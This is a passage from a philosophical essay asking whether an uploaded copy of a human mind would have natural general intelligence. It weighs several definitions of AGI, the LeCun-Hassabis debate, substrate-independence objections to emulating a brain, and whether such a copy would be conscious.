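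A brain that surgeons replace part by part is hard to classify under either definition above. Under Chalmers's stipulation, the patient becomes artificial as soon as a device replaces the first of some 86 billion neurons. Turing's rules exclude the patient, who was born in the usual manner, but admit the digital computer that the patient may end up running on. Excluding people and admitting computers must have seemed like a single decision in 1950. The finished system could also match an ordinary upload of the same patient in every part and differ only in its history. If one is natural and the other artificial, examining the machines won't reveal which is which.

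Editing an upload makes its design less natural by degrees. An operator might remove boredom, then grief. Engineers might also edit without quite intending to. If they can't measure some property of the neurons, they may train the model until it performs well and let the training fill in the missing values. The result will be partly human and partly whatever happened to work. Errors in the copy are a separate case, because evolution didn't produce them and no engineer chose them. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expects a cruder form of emulation to arrive before an accurate one and to produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

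There is no sharp point at which an edited upload stops being natural. Ordinary people also use artificial procedures, such as the long division they learned at school. Whether the copy still counts as natural seems to depend on whether its basic mental features, such as motives and ways of learning, come from the original person. A rough test would be whether someone who understands people in general, or who knew the original, can still predict what the copy will do.

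Human origin isn't enough to make intelligence natural, because a language model's intelligence would then arguably count as natural too. Sokolowski argued in 1988 that artificial intelligence sets in motion the thinking that people have embodied in writing. He compared writing to a neon "Hotel" sign, which keeps informing travellers after whoever put it up has left. He was discussing programs that stored the knowledge of pharmacists and similar experts, but his description fits language models even better.

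An upload has a better claim to being natural than a language model does, because it also inherits the brain organisation that produced the abilities. It learns by the human brain's rules, or as many of them as the engineers captured, while a language model learns by a procedure engineers devised. The upload's abilities still depend on the original's upbringing, though a purist could object that the upload never had one. For example, a lawyer's copy wouldn't know any law if the lawyer hadn't gone to law school.

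### How much of the dispute is about words

People can agree on every fact about a thing and still argue over what to call it. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives the example of Ishmael in *Moby-Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish while knowing that it has lungs and warm blood. The biologist Linnaeus, who denied that whales are fish, need not disagree with him about any facts. To test whether a dispute is only about a word, Chalmers recommends banning the word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree about anything. If they define the word differently, each definition can get its own label, such as "artificial-1" and "artificial-2".

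Suppose a follower of Koene and a follower of Eth describe an upload without using the word "artificial". Both will agree that people made it, that nobody invented its design and that it runs on chips, so they have nothing left to dispute about how to classify it. The same goes for someone who reserves "natural" for living tissue but accepts that the upload works just as its defenders expect. Someone who believes that an upload would only appear to think would still disagree with the others, even without the word. The dispute is therefore verbal for the first three senses and substantive for the fourth.

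This makes the first condition for natural general intelligence in a machine fairly easy to meet. An upload's intelligence is natural in the sense that its organisation came from evolution and upbringing, and the claim is coherent without any other sense of "natural". Heavy editing of the upload could make its intelligence no longer natural in this sense.

The three senses that lead only to disputes about words are still relevant to different practical questions. People make an upload on purpose, so somebody is responsible for its existence and for how many other copies exist. People also make the clone on purpose, but they don't own it, so making something doesn't prove ownership.

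The origin of the design affects whether people can improve the copy. Chalmers notes that emulation is not obviously an extendible method, one that people can easily refine to produce more intelligent systems. Past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it match the same brain more closely. Chalmers puts ordinary reproduction in the same category, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. A program that people wrote or trained is probably easier to improve.

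Eth thinks the design also matters for safety. An upload would have compassion and other human values to the extent that the original person did, and psychologists and psychiatrists would have some idea of how to screen it for antisocial tendencies. A neuromorphic system would have much of the brain's messiness without those safeguards. Eth expects safety to fall at first as designs become more like the brain, then rise steeply as they approach a copy of a particular person. The argument concerns systems that nobody has built, and Eth's curve is not based on data. But it suggests that a heavily edited upload could be more dangerous than an accurate one or a program written from scratch.

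The material affects speed and copying. Bostrom says that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Copying depends on having the mind as data, so buying a second CL1 doesn't duplicate what the cells in the first one have learned.

Chalmers says a verbal dispute can matter when it involves laws, contracts or terms with strong connotations. "Artificial" suggests both fakery and equipment, so a company that rents out uploads might like to call them AI, while the uploads might prefer another term. Statutes that define AI will have to either include or exclude uploads.

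A law firm might promise a client to keep artificial intelligence away from the client's papers, then give them to an upload of its senior partner. Whether it has broken the promise depends on what the client was worried about. A client who didn't want the papers on a server that thieves could break into has good reason to complain. One who wanted a human sense of when to keep quiet may have got that. One worried about software that makes up court cases needs to know how accurate the copy is. A client who objects to the firm manufacturing its staff would have to object to a human clone as well.

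## Whether one human mind is a general intelligence

Suppose engineers upload an exact copy of the mind of an accountant, a person of roughly average ability with a degree and twenty years in the job. The copy can prepare a tax return, follow a film and comfort a friend, but it can't take out an appendix. Whether it counts as a general intelligence depends on the standard it has to meet, and the leading definitions disagree about that standard.

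### Four definitions and one accountant

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the broadest definition. They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions, and it could even be a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

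- π is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, based on the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
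- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total.

One of Legg and Hutter's simple environments rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The accountant and the copy would both spot the pattern within a few turns. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue can only play chess, so it would miss the pattern, and its universal intelligence is very low.

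The formula depends only on behaviour, so an exact copy gets the accountant's score. Nobody knows that score, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter also set no pass mark. They expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments but find it hard to say how well in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They suspect that people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Running the copy faster wouldn't raise its score, because the formula counts turns between the agent and the environment, not seconds.

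OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The accountant's copy doesn't meet this definition, and neither does any individual human. Even at accounting, an exact copy only equals the original, unless it works faster or for longer hours. The plural "systems" could include a workforce of uploads, each copied from a person who is good at a different job. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the definition treats other kinds of work as less valuable, so an upload of a full-time parent would get little credit for parenting. The charter dates from 2018, and OpenAI's newer principles put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

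*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes AGI as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and grades it by performance. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, an "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A competent general system has to reach the 50th percentile across most tasks.

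If the skilled adults for each task are the people who practise it, the accountant's copy is competent at accounting but no better than an unskilled person at most other skilled work. An ordinary human mind therefore gets the lowest general grade, "emerging AGI". According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the framework gave AI systems of around 2024 the same grade. *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence* explains that general systems must also be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, and the copy does better on learning.

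The framework has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who prefer five. A finer scale would suit the accountant, whose abilities are much broader than a chess program's and much narrower than an economy's. The framework also lets a system count as general without doing anything physical, so lacking a body would not disqualify an upload.

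A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), drops the comparison with skilled practitioners. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system below the median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", while one above the median on all ten is likely to perform well in many real situations.

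Most people would not be above the median on all ten faculties. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but even if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would manage it. If the faculties were unrelated, the figure would be one in 1,024. So the accountant's copy probably has a "significant" weakness somewhere, like most of the people it works with.

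The fourth definition comes closest to describing the copy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It excludes physical skills and explicitly doesn't require the combined knowledge of all educated people. By this wording, the upload of a well-educated accountant hardly needs testing, because it copies the kind of person the definition uses as its standard.

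The scoring is stricter than the wording. Hendrycks and colleagues award up to ten points for each of ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Only a score of 100 counts as AGI, and it represents someone who has mastered all the areas tested, which is a higher standard than having a degree. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many accountants would miss at least one of these, and an accountant who can't keep a beat would lose some of the points for auditory processing.

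An exact copy of a well-educated adult could therefore fail a test based on well-educated adults. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise interprets the definition as requiring parity across the full profile of abilities. The problem seems to be the pass mark rather than the accountant. The copy would fail more seriously if its owner restarted it from the same file every morning, as MMAcevedo's operators do, because it would keep nothing from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia even if it scored 90.

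### LeCun and Hassabis

These definitions mostly treat human intelligence as the model of generality. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes the argument that followed. LeCun said that the term is really a name for human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess. People are bad at it compared with machines because they can't explore the tree of possible moves quickly enough or hold enough of it in memory. LeCun had made the same complaint in a talk in Paris, where he called AGI "kind of a misnomer", according to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

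Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but said that a general system's architecture is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He considers the human brain an approximate Turing machine, which is roughly a computer that can run any program given enough memory. He found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

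LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), arguing that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, people have finite time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

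A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any program by hand, but slowly. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. Someone who checked one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to match one second of its work. An upload might have more of Hassabis's "enough time", since it could run faster than a brain and perhaps for longer than a lifetime. But an exact copy would still have the accountant's working memory, so it would need the paper too.

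Much of this dispute disappears without the word "general". Both men accept that people can learn an impressive range of things and that machines beat them at chess. They still disagree about whether an ability counts if using it would take impossible amounts of time and memory. An employer has little reason to count such an ability. But humans already do most of the tasks an employer would give a copied human, so the blind spots LeCun describes would rarely matter in that work. They would matter to someone who hoped the copy could do what no person can.

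### One adult, a learner and a population

Hassabis's example of the 747 is evidence of a different kind of generality from the one an upload would have. No single person could design and build a 747. Thousands of people did it, and they had different training and relied on the work of many others. Generality can belong to any of three things:

- a trained adult, who can already do certain things;
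- the same adult's capacity to learn new trades;
- a population of different people, who between them can do nearly everything that humans do.

Goldfeder and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it. OpenAI's definition describes something closer to a population, because "most economically valuable work" is spread over thousands of occupations. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a single adult, including the ability to form new memories. Learning raises an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because an agent that works out an environment's pattern then collects more reward.

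Uploading one person copies an adult with the skills and knowledge they already have. It also copies their capacity to learn, if the engineers have captured the rules by which the brain changes with experience. It can't copy the range of abilities found across a population. So the upload has natural general intelligence in the sense that one ordinary person does. That is a real kind of generality, but much less than the phrase "whatever a person can do" might suggest, because "a person" can mean this particular person or any person at all.

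### The accountant in the operating theatre

Suppose a hospital asks the copy of the accountant's mind to remove an appendix this afternoon. The copy could read the consent form and check the bill, but it couldn't do the operation, even with an excellent robot body.

A copy of an accountant's mind might learn surgery. In the United States, a general surgeon typically spends four years in medical school and five in residency, and an accountant might need a year or two of science courses first. A copy that learns at the human rate would need just as long. Running it ten times faster would shorten the reading. Four years of medical school would take about five months if it were all bookwork, which it isn't. But residency would still take five years, because patients bleed and heal at their own speed, unless there were simulated patients good enough to train on.

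The copy might also be a bad surgeon. People differ in how steady their hands are, how well they picture a body in three dimensions and how they react to blood, and the accountant may never have had a reason to test these traits. But ordinary aptitude tests should work as well on an exact upload as on the accountant, because its abilities would correlate in the usual human way.

Copying becomes very useful once training has succeeded. After one copy has qualified as a surgeon, the hospital can make a thousand more without sending them to medical school, something no human profession can do. But each of these surgeons has been away from tax law for at least nine years, and a fresh copy from the original file knows the old tax law but no surgery. Combining both kinds of knowledge in one mind, as happens when Brin's originals inload their dittos, would be a separate feat of engineering.

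Copying a mind doesn't add variety. If the hospital makes a thousand copies of the untrained accountant, it still has nobody who can work on the wards. The copies could complete a thousand similar tax returns, but they are less useful for checking work because they share the same gaps. Suppose ten different accountants review a set of books, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain fraud. The chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If the reviewers are instead ten copies of one accountant, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the original never learned about that type of fraud, the chance that all ten miss it is still 30 per cent.

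The contrast is less extreme in practice. Real accountants read the same textbooks, so their mistakes aren't independent, and some of a copy's mistakes would be lapses of attention that another copy might catch. The copies could also diverge. An owner could send each to learn a different trade, and after a decade might have enough specialists to run a small town. But they would all have started with one person's talents and fears, and the owner would have paid for a thousand separate educations.

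### Why a better copy is not a cleverer one

Chalmers doubts that emulation is an extendible method, so engineers may not be able to keep improving a copied mind as they do other software. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Getting from AI to AI+ soon requires an extendible method or something that leads to one. Machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train the system for longer.

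An early emulation of the accountant might be full of errors, and correcting them would make it cleverer, but only until it was as clever as the accountant. Scanning a cleverer person would give a cleverer copy, but even the best possible result, a copy of the cleverest person who agreed to a scan, wouldn't be AI+.

Chalmers sees several ways around the problem. People could run emulations on faster hardware or in large clusters, modify them to increase their intelligence, or use them to learn how brains work and then build something else. He thinks emulation would probably help a great deal in finding an extendible method. But none of these gains would come from making the copy more accurate.

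Whether speed counts as intelligence is partly a matter of definition. Chalmers treats the two as independent, so a copy that differs only in running a thousand times faster is no more intelligent. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* notes that Bostrom calls such a system a "speed superintelligence", an intellect "just like a human mind but faster". At that speed, a copy of an accountant could do forty years of accounts in about fifteen days, which would be useful to clients whether or not it counted as greater intelligence. The extra time would also let the copy solve some problems that the accountant would have given up on, but it would be little help with a proof that the accountant could never have understood.

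Modifying the copy might raise that limit. But engineers would first have to know which changes would make a brain more intelligent without causing other damage, the kind of understanding that uploading was supposed to make unnecessary.

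## Whether human abilities would survive a change of material

An accountant's brain is mostly water, fat and protein. To copy the accountant's mind into a computer, engineers would have to reproduce its abilities in silicon. Ability here means only what a system does, such as completing a tax return correctly and giving the client a sensible answer. A copy could conceivably do all that without being conscious.

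### The emulation argument

The emulation argument in Chalmers's *The Singularity* has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and the emulation will be AI. The second premise assumes that no disaster, ban or lack of interest prevents emulation.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every organ other than the brain seems to fit this description, and there is no obvious biological reason to treat the brain as an exception. Someone can accept that the brain is a machine in this sense without believing that it works like a computer.

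The second premise rests on two further claims: that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating those processes is enough to emulate any machine. Even if both are true, the simulation could take far too much computation to be practical. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly write that the physical Church-Turing thesis, even if true, doesn't show that computing a brain is feasible. The thesis holds that an idealised computer with unlimited memory can compute any function that a physical system computes. In *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) notes that simulating a single interaction between proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. A working copy of a human mind would therefore need a method that takes less computation.

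The third premise is mostly a matter of definition. Chalmers takes emulation to mean simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. An emulation of an accountant would therefore behave much like the accountant and be about as intelligent. Measuring intelligence this way avoids the objection, from Searle and the philosopher Ned Block, that an emulation might have no mind.

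Defining intelligence this way makes the third premise very hard to deny, but it makes the argument depend more on the second. A detailed brain model that can't behave like the accountant isn't an emulation in Chalmers's sense, so anyone who doubts that a detailed model would work is doubting that people can make an emulation at all.

### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Thirst, for example, is caused by a lack of water and makes a person look for a drink. If the person also believes the tap water is unsafe, it makes them go to a shop. For a functionalist, any state that plays this role is thirst, whatever it is made of.

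Very different materials might support the same mental state, an idea philosophers call multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the usual example. An octopus has a nervous system quite unlike a person's, yet it may well feel pain. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that different creatures share psychological states in this way. More recent critics doubt that multiple realizability is as common as philosophers assumed, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*.

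One argument, which Cao attributes to Bechtel and Mundale, is that the octopus example compares brains in detail but pains only loosely. Human and octopus brains have a lot in common if we describe them as loosely as people usually describe pain. If we describe both in detail, the brains differ, but the pains probably do too. This is fairly good news for an employer, because "a correct tax return" is a very loose description that many different systems could satisfy.

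Doing a job requires less than functionalists usually require for a mind. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar retells the thought experiment of Blockhead, here a computer that runs a human body from spreadsheets. It finds the current state of the body's senses in the first column, sends the muscles the command in the second, and opens the sheet specified in the third. The entries make the body behave exactly as it would with its own brain. Most functionalists would say that Blockhead has no mind because its insides have the wrong organisation, but it would be as good an accountant as the original person.

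Nobody could build Blockhead. A table with a row for every possible message of 100 letters and spaces would need about 10^143 rows, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. A real machine has to work out its answers by some compact process, and uploading is a plan to copy the brain's process. Cao warns against confusing the answers with the process that produces them. A chess move is the same whether a machine speaks it or shows it on a screen, but that doesn't prove that the process for choosing it could run in any material.

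### Scale separation

Emulation requires a level of detail below which engineers can stop copying. Carboncopies' *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* gives the example of a program that lets a PC play Nintendo games. The program has to reproduce the console's inputs, outputs and operations on bits, but not the quality of its silicon.

This works because of scale separation. Suppose x(t) is the complete state of a brain at one moment, down to the molecules, and c(x(t)) is a coarser description, such as the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. Scale separation holds at the coarser level if there is a rule F that predicts the next coarse state from the current one and the inputs I, to within some tolerance:

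c(x(t+1)) ≈ F(I, c(x(t))).

Two brains with the same voltages and synapses, but their molecules in different places, would still have nearly the same voltages and synapses a moment later. If they wouldn't, the molecules matter and the model has to include them.

Sandberg and Bostrom point out that physicists can predict the large-scale behaviour of a laser without following its individual atoms. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so an accurate prediction requires simulating the whole microscale. They think the brain might have a cut-off, a scale below which the full detail isn't needed. It might lie at the synapse, where a simple model of its effects could replace the detailed chemistry, or at the point where concentrations of a chemical can stand in for individual molecules. If there is no cut-off at any usable scale, they say, whole brain emulation is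 infeasible.

Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This is evidence against models that average over large groups of neurons, but not against scale separation itself, because the cut-off could still lie inside the cell.

Doing a job competently also requires less precision than predicting exactly what a person will do. Two copies of the accountant might begin the same letter with different words and both give good advice. The details a model omits matter to an employer only if leaving them out makes the advice bad.

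### Gödel, quantum physics and rules

Some objectors deny that any computation could match human thought. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules able to express basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this that people are more sophisticated than any machine, since a person can see that the statement is true. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

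Chalmers replies that an artificial mind doesn't have to be a computer program. If the brain uses special physics, engineers could build a device that uses the same physics. That is a fair reply to Penrose, who accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, but it changes the proposal a good deal, because such a device wouldn't be an ordinary computer. Sandberg and Bostrom add that fundamental limits on scanning may be the main obstacle to a model at the quantum level.

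Lucas doesn't propose any special physics that a machine could use. A common reply to his argument is that a person can see that a Gödel sentence is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules their own brain follows. People can also do skilled work such as accounting without ever dealing with a Gödel sentence. Sandberg and Bostrom need to assume only that anything uncomputable in the brain has no relevant effect on behaviour.

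The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that human skill doesn't consist of following explicit rules. An experienced accountant may notice that a set of books looks wrong before being able to say why. Chalmers answers that a mechanical system can work by processes below the level of symbols, such as those in a neural network. An emulation would work this way because its rules describe how neurons and synapses change, not how to check accounts.

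### A body and a world

According to Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Dreyfus thought that neural networks, like symbolic programs based on explicit rules, leave out a person's situation in the world. Other writers consider the body the essential part of that situation.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) proposes that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though not sufficient. Part of the evidence is that every agent people agree is intelligent has a body. But every such agent also consists of living cells and has parents, so the examples can't show which of these features is essential. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats physical limits and the link between sensing and moving as part of intelligence itself, but concedes that the evidence doesn't establish that a disembodied system can't be generally intelligent. The evidence does support the claim that human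 concepts are grounded in the experience of sensing and moving.

An upload already has concepts of that kind. The accountant learned what "heavy" and "late" mean while living in a body, and a faithful copy would inherit that knowledge. It would still need a simulated or robotic body, which emulation plans already include. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing a simulated body by connecting a real animal to it and seeing whether the animal is fooled. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, think that either a virtual or a physical body would be enough, and that an agent could manage without one if its thinking were grounded another way.

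It is less clear how much of the body the copy needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that engineers can reproduce behaviour accurately by copying the brain and some parts of the body. People who are paralysed from the neck down can still do accounts, which suggests that accounting doesn't require much movement. But their brains still receive hormones, sugar and oxygen from a living body, and a copy would need a substitute for whichever of these affect its work.

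### Chemistry that does two jobs

Cao's main objection is harder to answer by adding equipment. No evolutionary pressure kept the brain's signalling separate from its maintenance, and Cao argues that the two cannot be separated. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Nitric oxide diffuses through tissue and affects cells without passing through a synapse. Astrocytes, brain cells that aren't neurons, directly control some behaviours in fruit flies, including the startle response. A model containing only neurons that fire or don't fire would leave out these processes.

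The objection also applies to gradual replacement. Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1980 that if chips gradually replaced a person's brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced, the person would in all likelihood keep talking. Cao replies that a cell's outputs should include the changes it makes to itself, since they alter how it will respond later. A chip would therefore have to keep matching the cell's responses as they changed, not just match them for a second.

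Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. If a chip takes a millisecond longer than a neuron, it is doing something slightly different, and a brain full of such chips will behave slightly differently. Chalmers answers, much as Sandberg and Bostrom do, that errors no larger than the brain's own noise don't matter: "a close approximation is as good as the real thing." Godfrey-Smith responds that this treats each operation separately. Neurons change as they work, so small differences between the brain and the copy will compound over time.

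The accountant and the copy would both change over ten years, and nobody would expect them to change in exactly the same way. An employer would only need the copy to remain a competent accountant. But it might gradually become a bad one, because the engineers left out the processes that keep a brain stable.

Godfrey-Smith is mainly concerned with consciousness and concedes a lot about what machines could do. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he accepts that a machine without a metabolism can really learn, remember and infer, in the broad senses of those words. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), he suggests that living tissue may make only a fine-grained difference to thinking but a big difference to feeling. Fine-grained differences might matter more in a concert violinist's work than in an accountant's.

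Cao's argument threatens the worker proposal more than Block's view does. Pelczar contrasts Cao's argument with Block's view that biology contributes something to the mind beyond its function. Even if Block is right, the copy's work would be just as good, but if Cao is right, non-living materials may be unable to perform the functions at all. However, Cao's doubts apply mainly to reproducing everything a brain does in ordinary life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter there. So a copy that only checks invoices is easier to defend against this objection than one that can do whatever the accountant can.

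Engineers could respond by adding the missing chemistry to the model. They might need to include the brain's electrical rhythms too, since people do better at memory tasks when a device on the scalp makes one of their slow rhythms more synchronised. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a correct model of neurons and their networks to produce any rhythms that arise from them. Godfrey-Smith points out that calculating a rhythm is different from physically having one, which may matter for consciousness. For an ability such as completing a tax return, it should be enough that the calculated rhythm affects the calculated neurons in the right way.

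This response fails if every scale matters. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) outlines the view of Milinkovic and Aru, who hold that processes from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms are so tightly coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. This view comes close to directly denying scale separation. But altering a computation doesn't necessarily ruin its result. For example, an accountant can still add after a glass of wine, even though the alcohol changes the chemistry of the whole brain.

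The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, makes a similar point about living things. They keep functioning despite constant disturbance, much as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it moves. If abilities persist in the same way, a model might capture them without including every molecule. Cao suspects that there may be no middle level at which such a description works. The wine example doesn't settle the question, because a brain coping with a disturbance can still use all its chemistry, which a simplified model would lack.

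Two recent papers connect ability to material through energy. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's argument that real information processing always needs energy and therefore depends on what the processor is made of. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a logically valid algorithm can still waste energy when run on the wrong hardware. These arguments give good reason to expect a silicon copy to use a different amount of energy from a brain, but they don't show that the copy would make mistakes in a task such as accounting.

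### Analog signals and noise

A digital computer stores each number with limited precision, while many quantities in the brain vary continuously. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, gives the example of the interval between two nerve impulses, which can have any length. Sandberg and Bostrom again appeal to noise, arguing that a digital model only needs steps smaller than the brain's random variation. For example, if noise shifts a neuron's voltage by 0.1 millivolts, a 16-bit number covering a range of 200 millivolts has steps more than thirty times smaller, at about 0.003 millivolts.

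Shores thinks this overlooks how noise helps a network learn: random variation lets it try out new connections. Shores cites a 1991 study by A. F. Murray in which analog noise helped neural networks learn better than digital noise did. Shores also says that the brain's noise may be "wild", meaning that extreme events are much more common than a bell curve predicts and each event affects later ones. The random numbers in an ordinary simulation might not behave like that.

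If noise is useful, the engineers will have to include it. Programs routinely generate noise with extreme values and long-lasting correlations, as well as independent values drawn from a bell curve. If the standard kind turned out to be wrong, engineers could measure the brain's noise and imitate it.

Shores also worries that wild noise would make the copy and the original diverge, and compares this to copying a slot machine. If the copy always produced the same results as the original, it would make the original predictable, but if it produced its own random results, it would share only the original's odds. This is a serious problem for someone who hopes to survive as the copy. But the same odds would be enough for a casino, and an accountant's employer has no more reason than the casino to want identical results.

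### Who answers for the work

Fenoglio objects to the idea that general intelligence could be detached from its setting and moved. The argument is about language models, but it would apply to uploads too. Fenoglio thinks that to make a commitment, rather than produce a sentence that looks like one, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge what it says and penalise it for mistakes. No capability test can show that a system has this standing, because that standing depends on the system's position among other people.

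*What General Intelligence Requires* argues that the body matters too, because much of the law can't meaningfully apply to an agent that can't be physically harmed and doesn't take up space.

The copy could still add up the figures correctly, but that is only part of the accountant's job. Investors rely on an accountant's signed audit report partly because someone will be in trouble if it is false. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for a working copy reflects this by requiring that the copy be able to fill a social role and that other people accept it in that role. A firm could avoid the problem by having a human sign the copy's work, but the human would then have to check it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the necessary standing.

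### Digital computers and other devices

Most objections about material are to digital computers, and those who raise them allow that some other artificial device might work. Penrose's argument is compatible with a machine that uses the right quantum processes. Milinkovic and Aru allow for a non-biological system organised like a living one. Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious machine would need new hardware but might not have to be alive. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, deny that computation alone can produce consciousness but leave open that something artificial could have it.

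Cao comes closer to ruling out everything except living tissue, but even that restriction would allow a copy grown from cells. A strong form of dualism would exclude every physical device, because it holds that a non-physical mind steers the brain and that nobody can reproduce its influence. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism but finds little evidence for this one.

However, an employer can't simply switch to another device. If the accountant's skills depended on the physical details of a special device, copying a file would no longer duplicate them. A thousand accountants could then cost nearly a thousand times as much as one.

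The worker proposal therefore requires only that a model of the accountant can do acceptable work for as long as the job lasts, at some level of detail that engineers can measure in a brain and afford to run. The copy doesn't have to feel thirst, be the same person as the original, or make the same choices, so the proposal doesn't depend on most of what philosophers debate about substrate independence. The objections give no good reason to think such a level is impossible in principle, but the arguments in favour don't show that it exists. Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing the idea on a small scale by training an animal such as a snail or an insect, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation still responds as the animal learned to.

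## Whether the copy would have a mind or only behave as if it did

Suppose the accountant's copy finishes tax returns, reassures anxious clients and complains about the new software in the accountant's usual words. It might still experience nothing. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is probably something it is like to be a bat, but not a stone. Seth defines intelligence separately, by what a system can do. In principle, consciousness and intelligence could each exist without the other, although some experiences seem to need some intelligence. Regret, for example, plausibly requires the ability to compare possible courses of action.

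If intelligence is a matter of ability, a copy that felt nothing could still have natural general intelligence. It would reach its answers by the same internal steps as the accountant, unlike Blockhead, the computer that produces the right output by looking up its every movement in a spreadsheet. Some philosophers think that real intelligence also requires understanding, and that even the right steps don't guarantee it. They would say that the unfeeling copy only behaves intelligently. That disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means, but whether the copy feels anything is a question of fact.

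### Replacing the accountant's brain one neuron at a time

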